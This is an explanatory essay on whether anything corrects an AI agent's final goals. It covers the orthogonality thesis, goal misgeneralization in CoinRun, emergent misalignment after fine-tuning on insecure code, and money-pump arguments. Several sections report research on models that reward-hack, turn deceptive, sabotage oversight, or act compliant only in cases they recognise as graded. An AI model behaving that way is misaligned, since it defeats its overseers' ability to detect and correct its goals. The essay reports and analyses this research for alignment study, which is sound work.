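# Whether anything in the environment corrects an agent's goals

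## What would it mean for the world to correct a goal?

Philosophers and AI researchers use the word "agent" for anything that chooses its actions based on what it believes and wants. People are agents, and on most accounts so are many animals, firms and some computer programs. A belief is the agent's view of how things are, such as that the river will flood this year, or that it has a 30% chance of flooding. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal, as when most people want a train ticket in order to travel.

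The world corrects false beliefs all the time. A farmer who expects a dry spring and plants on the flood plain loses the crop, and so has reason to expect something else next year. Corrective feedback consists of consequences that tend to remove the error that caused them, either by teaching the agent or by eliminating it. It is much less clear whether final goals get such feedback, and artificial intelligence has made the question practical. If the world corrects bad goals as it corrects false beliefs, a capable enough machine would end up with good goals whatever its makers had put in; otherwise, good goals have to come from somewhere else. "Good" here means humane values: concern for the welfare of others, including the weak, and for goods such as joy, love and beauty.

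### Two bettors with opposite goals

Suppose a river floods in three years out of ten. Each year a bookmaker offers two tickets for £50 each, one that pays £100 if the river floods and one that pays £100 if it doesn't. Two agents each buy one ticket a year. One agent, the planter, wants as many trees in the valley as possible, and the other, the feller, wants as few as possible. Planting or felling a tree costs £10.

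An agent that puts the chance of a flood at its true value, 30%, buys the no-flood ticket and gains on average 0.7 × £100 − £50 = £20 a year. An agent that puts the chance at 80% buys the flood ticket. It expects to gain £30 and in fact loses £20 on average, since 0.3 × £100 − £50 = −£20. Counted in trees per year:

| | Believes 30% (true) | Believes 80% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Planter | 2 more trees planted | 2 fewer trees planted |
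| Feller | 2 more trees felled | 2 fewer trees felled |

In either row, the false belief leaves the agent four trees a year worse off by its own standard. The planter and the feller want opposite things, but both would agree that 80% is a mistake. Evidence against it also builds up quickly. Three floods in ten years is about 340 times more probable if the yearly chance is 30% than if it is 80%.

Moving down a column, which changes the goal but not the belief, has no such cost. If the planter is given the feller's goal and its belief stays accurate, it still wins £20 a year and gets what it now wants. Its former self would have been appalled, but that judgement comes from the old goal, not from any flood or losing ticket. The ten-year record was strong evidence against the 80% estimate, but it is equally probable whichever goal the agent has, so it is not evidence against either goal.

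In decision theory, an agent rates an action *a* by its expected utility, the sum over possible outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). P is the probability the agent gives to an outcome, and U, its utility function, assigns the outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Bayes' rule specifies how an observation should change P, but there is no corresponding rule for using an observation to improve U.

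The world can correct instrumental goals, as it can beliefs. The planter's wish for money rests on the belief that money buys saplings, so a sensible planter would drop the wish if saplings went off the market. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same distinction between instrumental and final goals. He argues that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, but has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because an agent that no longer wants something is less likely to bring it about.

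The numbers are this clear partly because the example is simplified. Money serves both goals equally well, the two agents never meet, and nobody else in the valley minds what happens to the trees. If saws cost more than saplings, or the townspeople refused to sell bread to anyone who felled trees, the environment might put pressure on the agents' goals.

### The claim in its original form

The best-known wording of the asymmetry comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) smarter than people would kill everyone. According to point 21, questions about what the environment is like have something like a single answer, and even a simple process that adjusts an agent by its results will push the agent toward that answer. When a belief is wrong, reality "hits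 back" at the agent's predictions. The choice of a utility function, by contrast, has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". A fixpoint here is a set of goals that an agent would keep after thinking it over, so the planter's goal and the feller's goal can each be one.

The passage then makes a narrower claim than its slogan. Yudkowsky writes that reality doesn't "hit back" against a system that fits the loss function (the score that training lowers by adjusting a model's parameters) on a particular range of test cases but goes wrong on a wider range. His complaint is that nothing corrects the system outside the cases that the trainers score. He doesn't deny that training pushes on it within those cases. Whether a loss function can correct wrong goals as thoroughly as the world corrects wrong predictions is a separate dispute.

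Yudkowsky's explanation, in point 22, is that general intelligence exists because a fairly simple structure underlies good thinking about almost anything, so a process that finds this structure for one purpose also becomes able to think well for others. He sees no comparably simple core to having the right goals, and concludes that an agent's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good conduct will. His evidence is theoretical, apart from the analogy with human evolution, which he counts as one data point.

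Nate Soares, also of MIRI, put the argument in terms of attractors, which are states that many different starting points lead to. In a 2022 essay, he argued that general capability is an attractor because quite different training tasks share a simple logical structure, and so teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. But this attractor has a "free parameter", which is what the agent is optimising for. In the valley, both bettors can become equally good at forecasting floods without that settling what happens to the trees.

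Soares adds that no "analogously-strong" attractor pulls an AI's objectives toward the ones its makers prefer. Strictly, this is a comparison that allows for a weaker pull. A few lines later he drops the qualifier and writes that there is "no analogous alignment well", where alignment means having the goals one's makers intended. He argues for the comparison in the essay, but allows that a reader might need the counterarguments worked through before finding it convincing.

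The wording leaves room for a weak claim and a strong one, and it matters which he and Yudkowsky are defending. The weak claim is that competence does not by itself push an agent toward particular final goals. MIRI's *The Problem* makes nearly the same claim: "Docility and goal agreement don't come for free with high capability levels." This claim is substantive, since it would be false if, for instance, indifference to other people's suffering made an agent worse at predicting floods. The strong claim is that there is no pressure on final goals at all.

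The strong claim looks false even on the theory these writers share. Bostrom lists several situations in which a rational agent would change its own final goals. Partners might refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, which would give the agent a reason to start valuing kept promises for their own sake and to let the partners check that it does. Other agents might also care what it wants and reward or punish it accordingly. One real instance of either would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. And even if competence doesn't supply good goals, we can't conclude that nothing else in the environment does without examining what else is there.

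### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

People often substitute a related idea, the orthogonality thesis, for the weak claim in arguments, but the two are different. Bostrom states the thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain due on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be superb at planning.

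Defenders of the orthogonality thesis qualify it quite heavily. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, grants that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Setting those cases aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Anyone who denies this has to hold that, for some goal, no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce a capable agent that pursues it. Armstrong finds that claim extraordinarily strong.

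The encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, by Yudkowsky and others, also reads the thesis as saying that at least one such agent exists in the space of possible designs, so some architectures may still suit only some goals. The entry also gives a stronger form, in which an agent can want paperclips without being twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and wanting paperclips is no harder than working out how to make them. It argues against "inevitablists", who think that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life instead.

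None of this settles which goals are likely. Bostrom thinks that one can often predict an agent's goals from its designers' intentions, if they are competent, or from the human brain it copies. Armstrong says that he will not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops. Statements of the thesis still tend to shift from "possible" to "equally likely", and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out an example in Armstrong's paper. Armstrong's fallback version of the thesis is that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but the more natural reading is that high intelligence is about as likely to occur with any one set of motives as with any other.

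*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* accepts the orthogonality thesis but objects that it isn't very informative about the agents anyone is likely to meet. That seems fair. A raindrop could in principle rest anywhere on a hillside, but nearly all the rain ends up in the valley. The thesis rules out the view that intelligence must bring some particular goal with it. It is compatible with a strong tendency toward humane values, a strong tendency away from them, or no tendency either way.

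### Changing one agent and changing a population

If the world does correct goals, it could do so by changing a single agent over its life or by changing the make-up of a whole population. Within a single agent, the correction could come from learning or reflection. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay from Goodfire AI, gives two cases that show how differently these processes affect skills and desires.

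In one case, training has left an AI model with a sound general method for logarithms and a habit of guessing that the answer starts with a 2. The habit produces wrong answers, which make code fail or a simulated suspension bridge behave absurdly, and a capable model tracks down the fault. In the other case, training has left the model with a wish to do things that seem nice and also to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this wish and even dislike it, but what it does about it depends on what else it currently wants. It might drop the manipulation, drop the niceness, or merge the two into something new. The essay describes this as movement toward "a fixed point of its current goals, not an external reference".

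In a thought experiment from the *Orthogonality Thesis* entry, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders, and by his present values they are bad. A machine that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill for kindness on the same reasoning. The argument works best for an agent that knows exactly what it wants. People mostly don't, and Bostrom suggests that this may be why they often seem happy to let their final goals drift. But a goal can drift without being corrected. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains a dialogue between two birds. One expects that aliens who thought long enough would see what they were missing and give themselves a sense of humour and the correct number of stones in their nests. The other can imagine the aliens changing their goals,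 but asks why they would pick those exact changes.

Reflection can still lead an agent to humane goals if the agent starts with the right drives. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the same website, allows that wiser people may tend to resolve a conflict between spite and harmony in favour of harmony, but adds that AIs by default lack the human drives behind that conflict. How far that holds for a given AI depends on how it was trained, not on how it reflects.

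Selection can make a goal less common in a population without changing any agent's goals. If the valley starts with 100 planters and 100 fellers, and the townspeople drive out a tenth of the remaining fellers each year, about 35 fellers are left after ten years. Their share of the population has fallen from a half to roughly a quarter, though none of them has changed goals. A selection pressure is a tendency for agents with some trait to survive, spread or stay in use more often than agents without it. Training an AI resembles both learning and selection. It changes a single network, as learning does, but the loss function determines the changes, not the network's own judgement. *AGI Ruin* accordingly groups gradient descent, the usual method of making these changes, with natural selection.

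### Four tests for a proposed pressure

Someone who thinks that the environment does correct goals has to point to a pressure that does the correcting. Four questions apply to any such proposal:

1. Does the pressure act on final goals, or only on behaviour?
2. What does it favour?
3. Does it last as the agent grows stronger?
4. Do humane values result?

A pressure has to pass all four to secure humane values without outside help, because failing any one leaves agents a way to end up without those values.

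The townspeople, for example, can see felled trees but not the wish to fell them, so a tree feller who plants a few saplings whenever someone is watching gets to stay. AI developers have the same difficulty. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward and acquire internal goals that conflict with human interests. MIRI makes the related point that an AI can act docile when that is convenient without being docile.

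A pressure that does change an agent's final goals may not make them more humane. One reason Bostrom gives for an agent to edit its own goals is to save storage. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never make a difference, the agent may do better to delete it. This pressure favours goals that take less memory to store.

Strength matters because many pressures work only on agents that need something from others. The townspeople can drive out a feller who depends on them for bread, but they have much less power over one that bakes its own. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose. A pressure might therefore restrain weak agents for a long time, then stop working about when their goals begin to matter most.

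A pressure can overcome all of these difficulties and still produce the wrong result. An agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake because its partners demand it. Its final goal has changed, the new goal is a decent one, and the change might last if its partners remain strong enough to be worth dealing with. But a world full of such agents could still do nothing for anyone too weak to be offered a contract, even if the agents honoured every contract they signed.

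## Does training correct goals as the world corrects beliefs?

Training is the most direct pressure on what an AI wants, because the people who run it choose what it rewards and penalises. Yudkowsky accepts that training puts pressure on a system in the cases the trainers score. The main question in a public exchange between Rob Bensinger of MIRI and a critic who writes as 1a3orn is how much this concession weakens Yudkowsky's position.

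### The exchange between Bensinger and 1a3orn

Bensinger had restated the asymmetry between beliefs and goals by saying that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. 1a3orn answered that this depends on the training, because a loss function penalises whatever its designers choose. If half of a model's training examples and half of its test examples are about doing the right thing, a wrong preference raises the loss just as a false belief does, so we should expect the model to learn to act in ways its makers like.

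Bensinger asked 1a3orn to imagine developers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. He agreed that current techniques put some pressure on the AI to have this goal, but thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure the world puts on beliefs. For one thing, the AI might end up wanting to calculate digits of pi and believing that making diamonds would help, perhaps because it had worked out that its programmers wanted diamonds. It would then make diamonds as diligently as an AI that wanted them for their own sake, so nothing would select against its actual goal.

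He also repeated the weak claim, that becoming competent doesn't give an AI the intended goal. Whatever makes an AI better at some Atari games tends to help with others, but doesn't make it care more about diamonds. An AI that has picked up part of the goal, say a liking for carbon atoms, is under no extra pressure to pick up the rest. Bensinger thought the same of human values. Having half of them doesn't push an agent to acquire the other half, whereas an agent with half of the useful capabilities will tend to want the others.

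1a3orn disputed this last claim, arguing that an AI that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it's fine to lie to Nazis, will sometimes give answers that its trainers mark down, and further training will teach it the exception. Feedback becomes finer as the mistakes become smaller, just as a simulated walker learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly. 1a3orn also objected to the idea of attractors that exist independently of how an AI is trained. On 1a3orn's view, trainers control every adjustment and can use the same lesson to teach an AI not to hurl coffee across the kitchen when asked for coffee and not to kill everyone when asked for a cure for cancer.

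I think 1a3orn is right that training can correct preferences, and Bensinger's remark about Atari games doesn't deny it.

According to one argument, good goals need feedback of their own, which 1a3orn proposes to supply. But this more detailed feedback depends on trainers continuing to grade behaviour and notice new mistakes, so it extends only as far as their grading does. It remains disputed whether grading behaviour can determine what an agent wants, and whether some good values lead to others without further grading.

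### Why a score on behaviour leaves the goal open

Training scores a model on its actions. Let *D* be the set of training situations, π(*s*) the model's action in situation *s*, and ℓ(*s*, π(*s*)) the penalty for that action. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of ℓ over *D*. The model's goal is not in this formula, so it affects the score only through the actions it leads to.

Two goals that lead to the same actions everywhere in *D* get the same score, even if they would lead to different actions elsewhere. If those actions are also the best available, neither goal produces an error for training to remove. Which goal the model ends up with then depends on other things, such as how the network started out, how the algorithm searches, and which goal is easier to learn.

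The standard demonstration is now old, and it used small networks that played arcade games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

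The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin. The reward was correctly specified, since agents received it only for getting the coin.

A further test showed that the reward constrained the goal so loosely that a single training run gave two parts of one agent different wrong goals. Each agent had a policy that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was on the way. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy took the agent through it and kept going all 114 times the agent reached it.

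In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for, as if collecting them were a final goal rather than a means of opening chests.

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix, which supports 1a3orn's position. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coin over the last fifth of each level, and the agents then went for it wherever it was. But in mazes where the target was a piece of cheese, the agents kept relying on its usual location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In each case, somebody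 also had to know which two goals the training needed to distinguish.

Beliefs can be underdetermined in the same way. An agent that has met only red lava might wrongly believe that blue lava is safe. Its scores on the red levels wouldn't reveal the mistake, but stepping into blue lava would. An agent that runs past a coin faces no such consequence unless someone is still giving out rewards. So outside training, the world still corrects an agent's beliefs, but its goals are corrected only if someone keeps providing feedback.

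An agent's designers can do part of the work of correcting its goals in advance. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without reward information and still generalised to pursuing the coin. Its designers had given it an algorithm for extending concepts to new cases, so the help came from them rather than from the levels.

Bensinger's agent that makes diamonds for the sake of pi is harder to correct than the CoinRun agents. Trainers can't expose it by adding more varied cases, because it will do what they want in any case it recognises as theirs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that today's large models can reason about how people evaluate them, which an agent would need to do to comply in this way. Trainers also can't include some cases at all. As Bensinger pointed out, nobody can penalise an AI for destroying the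 world, because nobody would be left to do it.

### Whether some values bring others along

Bensinger's claim that having half of human values does not pull an agent toward the rest can be tested, and since 2025 many researchers have run experiments that bear on it. The first results concerned bad values. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had a security flaw and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

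For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code in conversations where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group showed the effect, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether malice is needed to explain the assistant's answer.

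The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more susceptible, so the effect may matter more as models grow, though thirteen models is a small sample for establishing a trend.

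To investigate the mechanism behind emergent misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Bad advice in any one of the fields produced broad misalignment. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Broad misalignment also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model gets a single score for each answer and no bad example to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy for training to find, perhaps because the model already represents it.

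The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features, to see what had changed inside the models. One feature was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text of its initial, general training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

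In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

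Other researchers dispute this account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. They could predict much of the bad behaviour from how close a test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. On their account, the bad values spread to neighbouring subjects without the model taking on a character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the spread is still contested.

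Either explanation counts against a strict reading of Bensinger's claim, since changing one part of a model's conduct changes other parts that nobody graded. The change is also hard to confine. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

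Reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, can also lead to other misconduct, though less uniformly. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also studied this spread, in a training process like the one used for the company's products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team substantially reduced the spread with instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable during training. As with the insecure code for teaching, the spread depended on what the behaviour implied about the model as well as on the behaviour itself.

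### Whether good values spread as well

The reverse experiment is more relevant to humane values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

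In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health and the 19 tests were all about other topics. The model still did better on 17 of them. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain from a few conversations about health, though a good deal of cheating remained. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could have been chance.

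These results support 1a3orn's argument and in one way go further, because the improvements extended to subjects for which the new data gave no feedback. But one good trait seems to have only a modest effect on another. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI's models on many tests of good conduct, the average correlation between tests was about 0.11, on a scale where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically. This was more than chance would produce, but a model's result on one test was still a poor predictor of its result on another. The researchers were also testing their own company's models, partly with internal tests.

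Good conduct can generalize beyond the training examples, and quite different moral outlooks can generalize with it. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a small open model with no safety training. They wrote four constitutions, or sets of principles, for it: one based on the consequences of acts, one on duties, one on the virtues of a flourishing agent, and one on accepting human authority and serving human ends. The safety examples covered only harassment for some versions of the model and only illegal acts for others.

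All four constitutions made the model safer in areas the examples didn't cover. Each also gave the model the outlook behind its principles. For example, a model trained on consequentialist answers about a narrow subject later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. The same polite refusals could therefore come from a moral equal or an obedient servant, and the model learned whichever outlook the examples were written from. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that prosocial values can have harmful side effects if a model associates them with harmful behaviour.

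Bensinger's claim is therefore too strong for models trained on human writing. In that writing, honesty tends to appear alongside other decent traits and cruelty alongside other vices, which would explain why training a model on one trait also brings in some of the related ones. But this effect spreads vices as well as virtues. It also reflects the text a model was trained on, not a general fact about goals, so it gives no reason to expect the same of an AI that learned its values some other way.

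### What developers can train away or reject

Developers who find a bad trait can try to train it out. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. This looks like how the world quickly corrects false beliefs.

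Some of that speed may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), good examples also seemed to restore a model almost at once, but much of the effect came from differences in answer length. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Correction can also miss misbehavior that appears only in situations nobody tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned.

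They got a similar result by training a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. As in CoinRun, but with a far more capable system, the training data fitted both a generally decent assistant and one that was decent except around fish, and the model learned something closer to the second.

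Further training helped even in the suspicious contexts. After 10,000 good conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the coding instruction. That was still about ten times its rate without the instruction, so a developer who checked only the usual questions would wrongly think the problem had gone.

Developers also select among models when they choose which version to keep, train further or release, somewhat as the townspeople select among fellers. Schreiber and Goldstein show how this could work within a single training run. They saved copies of each model as it learned to write insecure code, and looked for the last copy that showed no measurable misalignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs that produced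 misalignment, a developer could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill.

OpenAI's models also improved from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5 on the trait tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues built, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. The scores reflect both training and selection, and don't show how much each contributed.

Selection of this kind keeps models that pass tests, and the fish-recipe model would pass the usual ones. Better tests would catch more such models, as would examining their internals. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who rejected models because of this increase would be selecting on something closer to motives than behaviour is. But the researchers knew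 which misbehaviour to look for, and they say an unknown kind would be harder to find.

### How much supervision the argument assumes

All of these corrections need people who can tell good conduct from bad. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that this is less of a limit than it seems, and that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities do. Steven Byrnes's 2025 review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarises the case for this view, which is that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. An unsure AI could ask, or act cautiously.

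Byrnes explains the opposite view, that of Yudkowsky and Soares, by picturing an AI that discovers new options on its own. The AI repeatedly produces ideas, keeps those that hold up, and builds on them. Failed experiments eliminate bad ideas, but nothing similar eliminates bad motives.

Byrnes thinks human evolution is a poor model for AI training and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a liking for sweet food, an aversion to pain and various social instincts, and checks that they do well in the Africa of the time. Then she leaves them alone until 2025. People still have all these drives, but they have used their new knowledge to make ice cream, video games and contraceptives, which Ev's checks didn't cover. She would be surprised by the result, though she might be either pleased or horrified.

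Byrnes uses Ev's absence to reconcile the two sides. Optimists tend to picture people working alongside the AI, seeing each new option as it appears and saying what they think of it. 1a3orn's finer feedback can then continue for as long as the AI keeps learning. Pessimists picture an AI that goes round the loop many times without anyone following what it does. Its motives then have to survive changes that no trainer saw, and the score that shaped them no longer corrects them.

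Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects people to build AIs that run the loop by themselves. He thought the public models of early 2025 had done little of this so far, but warned that his information might already be out of date. Wang and colleagues add that as models surpass people, trainers may find it harder to give good feedback, and undetected cheating could spread into wider misconduct. Supervision would then weaken even if people were still present.

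One reader of the review replied that AI developers give their models far more guidance than Ev gave humans. A language model has read millions of personal anecdotes, along with court judgments and books of moral philosophy, whereas Ev supplied only some crude drives. The experiments on how values spread partly support this, since they suggest that a model picks up more from its reading than its trainers grade. But they tested models after fairly short training, so they can't show whether those values would last through a long period of independent discovery.

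Byrnes also considers having developers try to give AIs social and moral drives like those of humans, and then accept, without correcting it, whatever the AIs came to want after learning and reflection. People already hand the future to each new generation without knowing what it will want, and are mostly content to do so. He doesn't think the usual ways of training AIs would produce those social and moral drives by default.

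## Do consistency and the need for resources favour some goals over others?

Training pushes an AI toward goals that its trainers chose. Even without a trainer, an agent's interest in getting what it wants pushes it to make its preferences consistent and to acquire resources. Other people can take money from an agent whose preferences contradict one another, and almost any agent can do more with more resources. If either pressure favoured some final goals over others, the environment would be correcting agents' goals.

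### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the best-known example of exploitable preferences, which dates from 1955. A university dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because he would accept $500 less for the higher rank. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank.

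The candidate starts with A. He slips the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to repeat the exchanges. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The cycle of preferences causes the losses and removing it would end them, so they look like corrective feedback on what someone wants, but there are many ways to remove the cycle. If the candidate has a strict preference within each pair of contracts, his preferences can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Two are cycles, the one above and its reverse. The other six are the ordinary rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. With any of these six, each swap he pays for moves him up his own ranking, so after at most two swaps he has his favourite and the dean has nothing left to sell him.

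The candidate can't even tell from his losses which preference to give up, because dropping any one of the three would protect him equally well. If he stops preferring C to A, his favourite is A. If he stops preferring A to B, his favourite is B, and if he stops preferring B to C, it is C.

Now suppose the strong look after the weak in world A, ignore them in world B, and prey on them in world C. An agent that ranks these worlds A, B, C from best to worst is safe from the money pump, and so is one that ranks them C, B, A. The threat of exploitation pushes an agent to rank its options consistently, but doesn't affect which one it ranks first.

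Whether the loss is a harm also depends on what the agent already wants. Gustafsson notes that money has no special connection with rationality, so freely losing it isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more. The bribes harm the candidate only because he would rather keep his dollars. A flood, by contrast, shows that a forecast of dry weather was wrong, whatever the forecaster wanted.

### Whether agents have to be consistent at all

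Many writers on AI safety have claimed more for this kind of argument. They hold that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent is liable to needlessly lose things it values unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, and they infer that advanced AIs will act this way. If they are wrong, exploitation may not determine even the form of an agent's preferences.

A candidate who knows all the dean's offers in advance can avoid most of the loss without changing his preferences. He can see that if he buys B, he will then pay to get A back, and will have spent $60 in total to end up where he began. So he pays $20 for C, which he prefers to A, and stops there. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but argues that other arrangements of offers can exploit agents with cyclical preferences even when they look ahead.

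The main dispute is about a different requirement, completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If neither is true, the agent has a preferential gap, which can be distinguished from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

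Elliott Thornley uses this example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviews the results that people call coherence theorems and finds that none of them supports the claim. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Other results are, but they either restrict only an agent's beliefs or assume completeness from the start. Some readers objected that "coherence theorem" had always been a looser label. Even so, the case for completeness has to rest on money pumps, which need their own assumptions.

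The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that owns the egg and has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. The agent can keep the egg, or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences permit it to give up the egg and then to take the egg minus a dollar. If it does both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Gustafsson concludes that giving up the egg was irrational. He reasons that a series of choices that ends in a needless loss must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational. The agent had no preference between the options in the second choice, so the irrational choice must have been the first. And since a choice can't become irrational because of what the agent does later, giving up the egg would have been irrational even if the agent had then taken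 the album.

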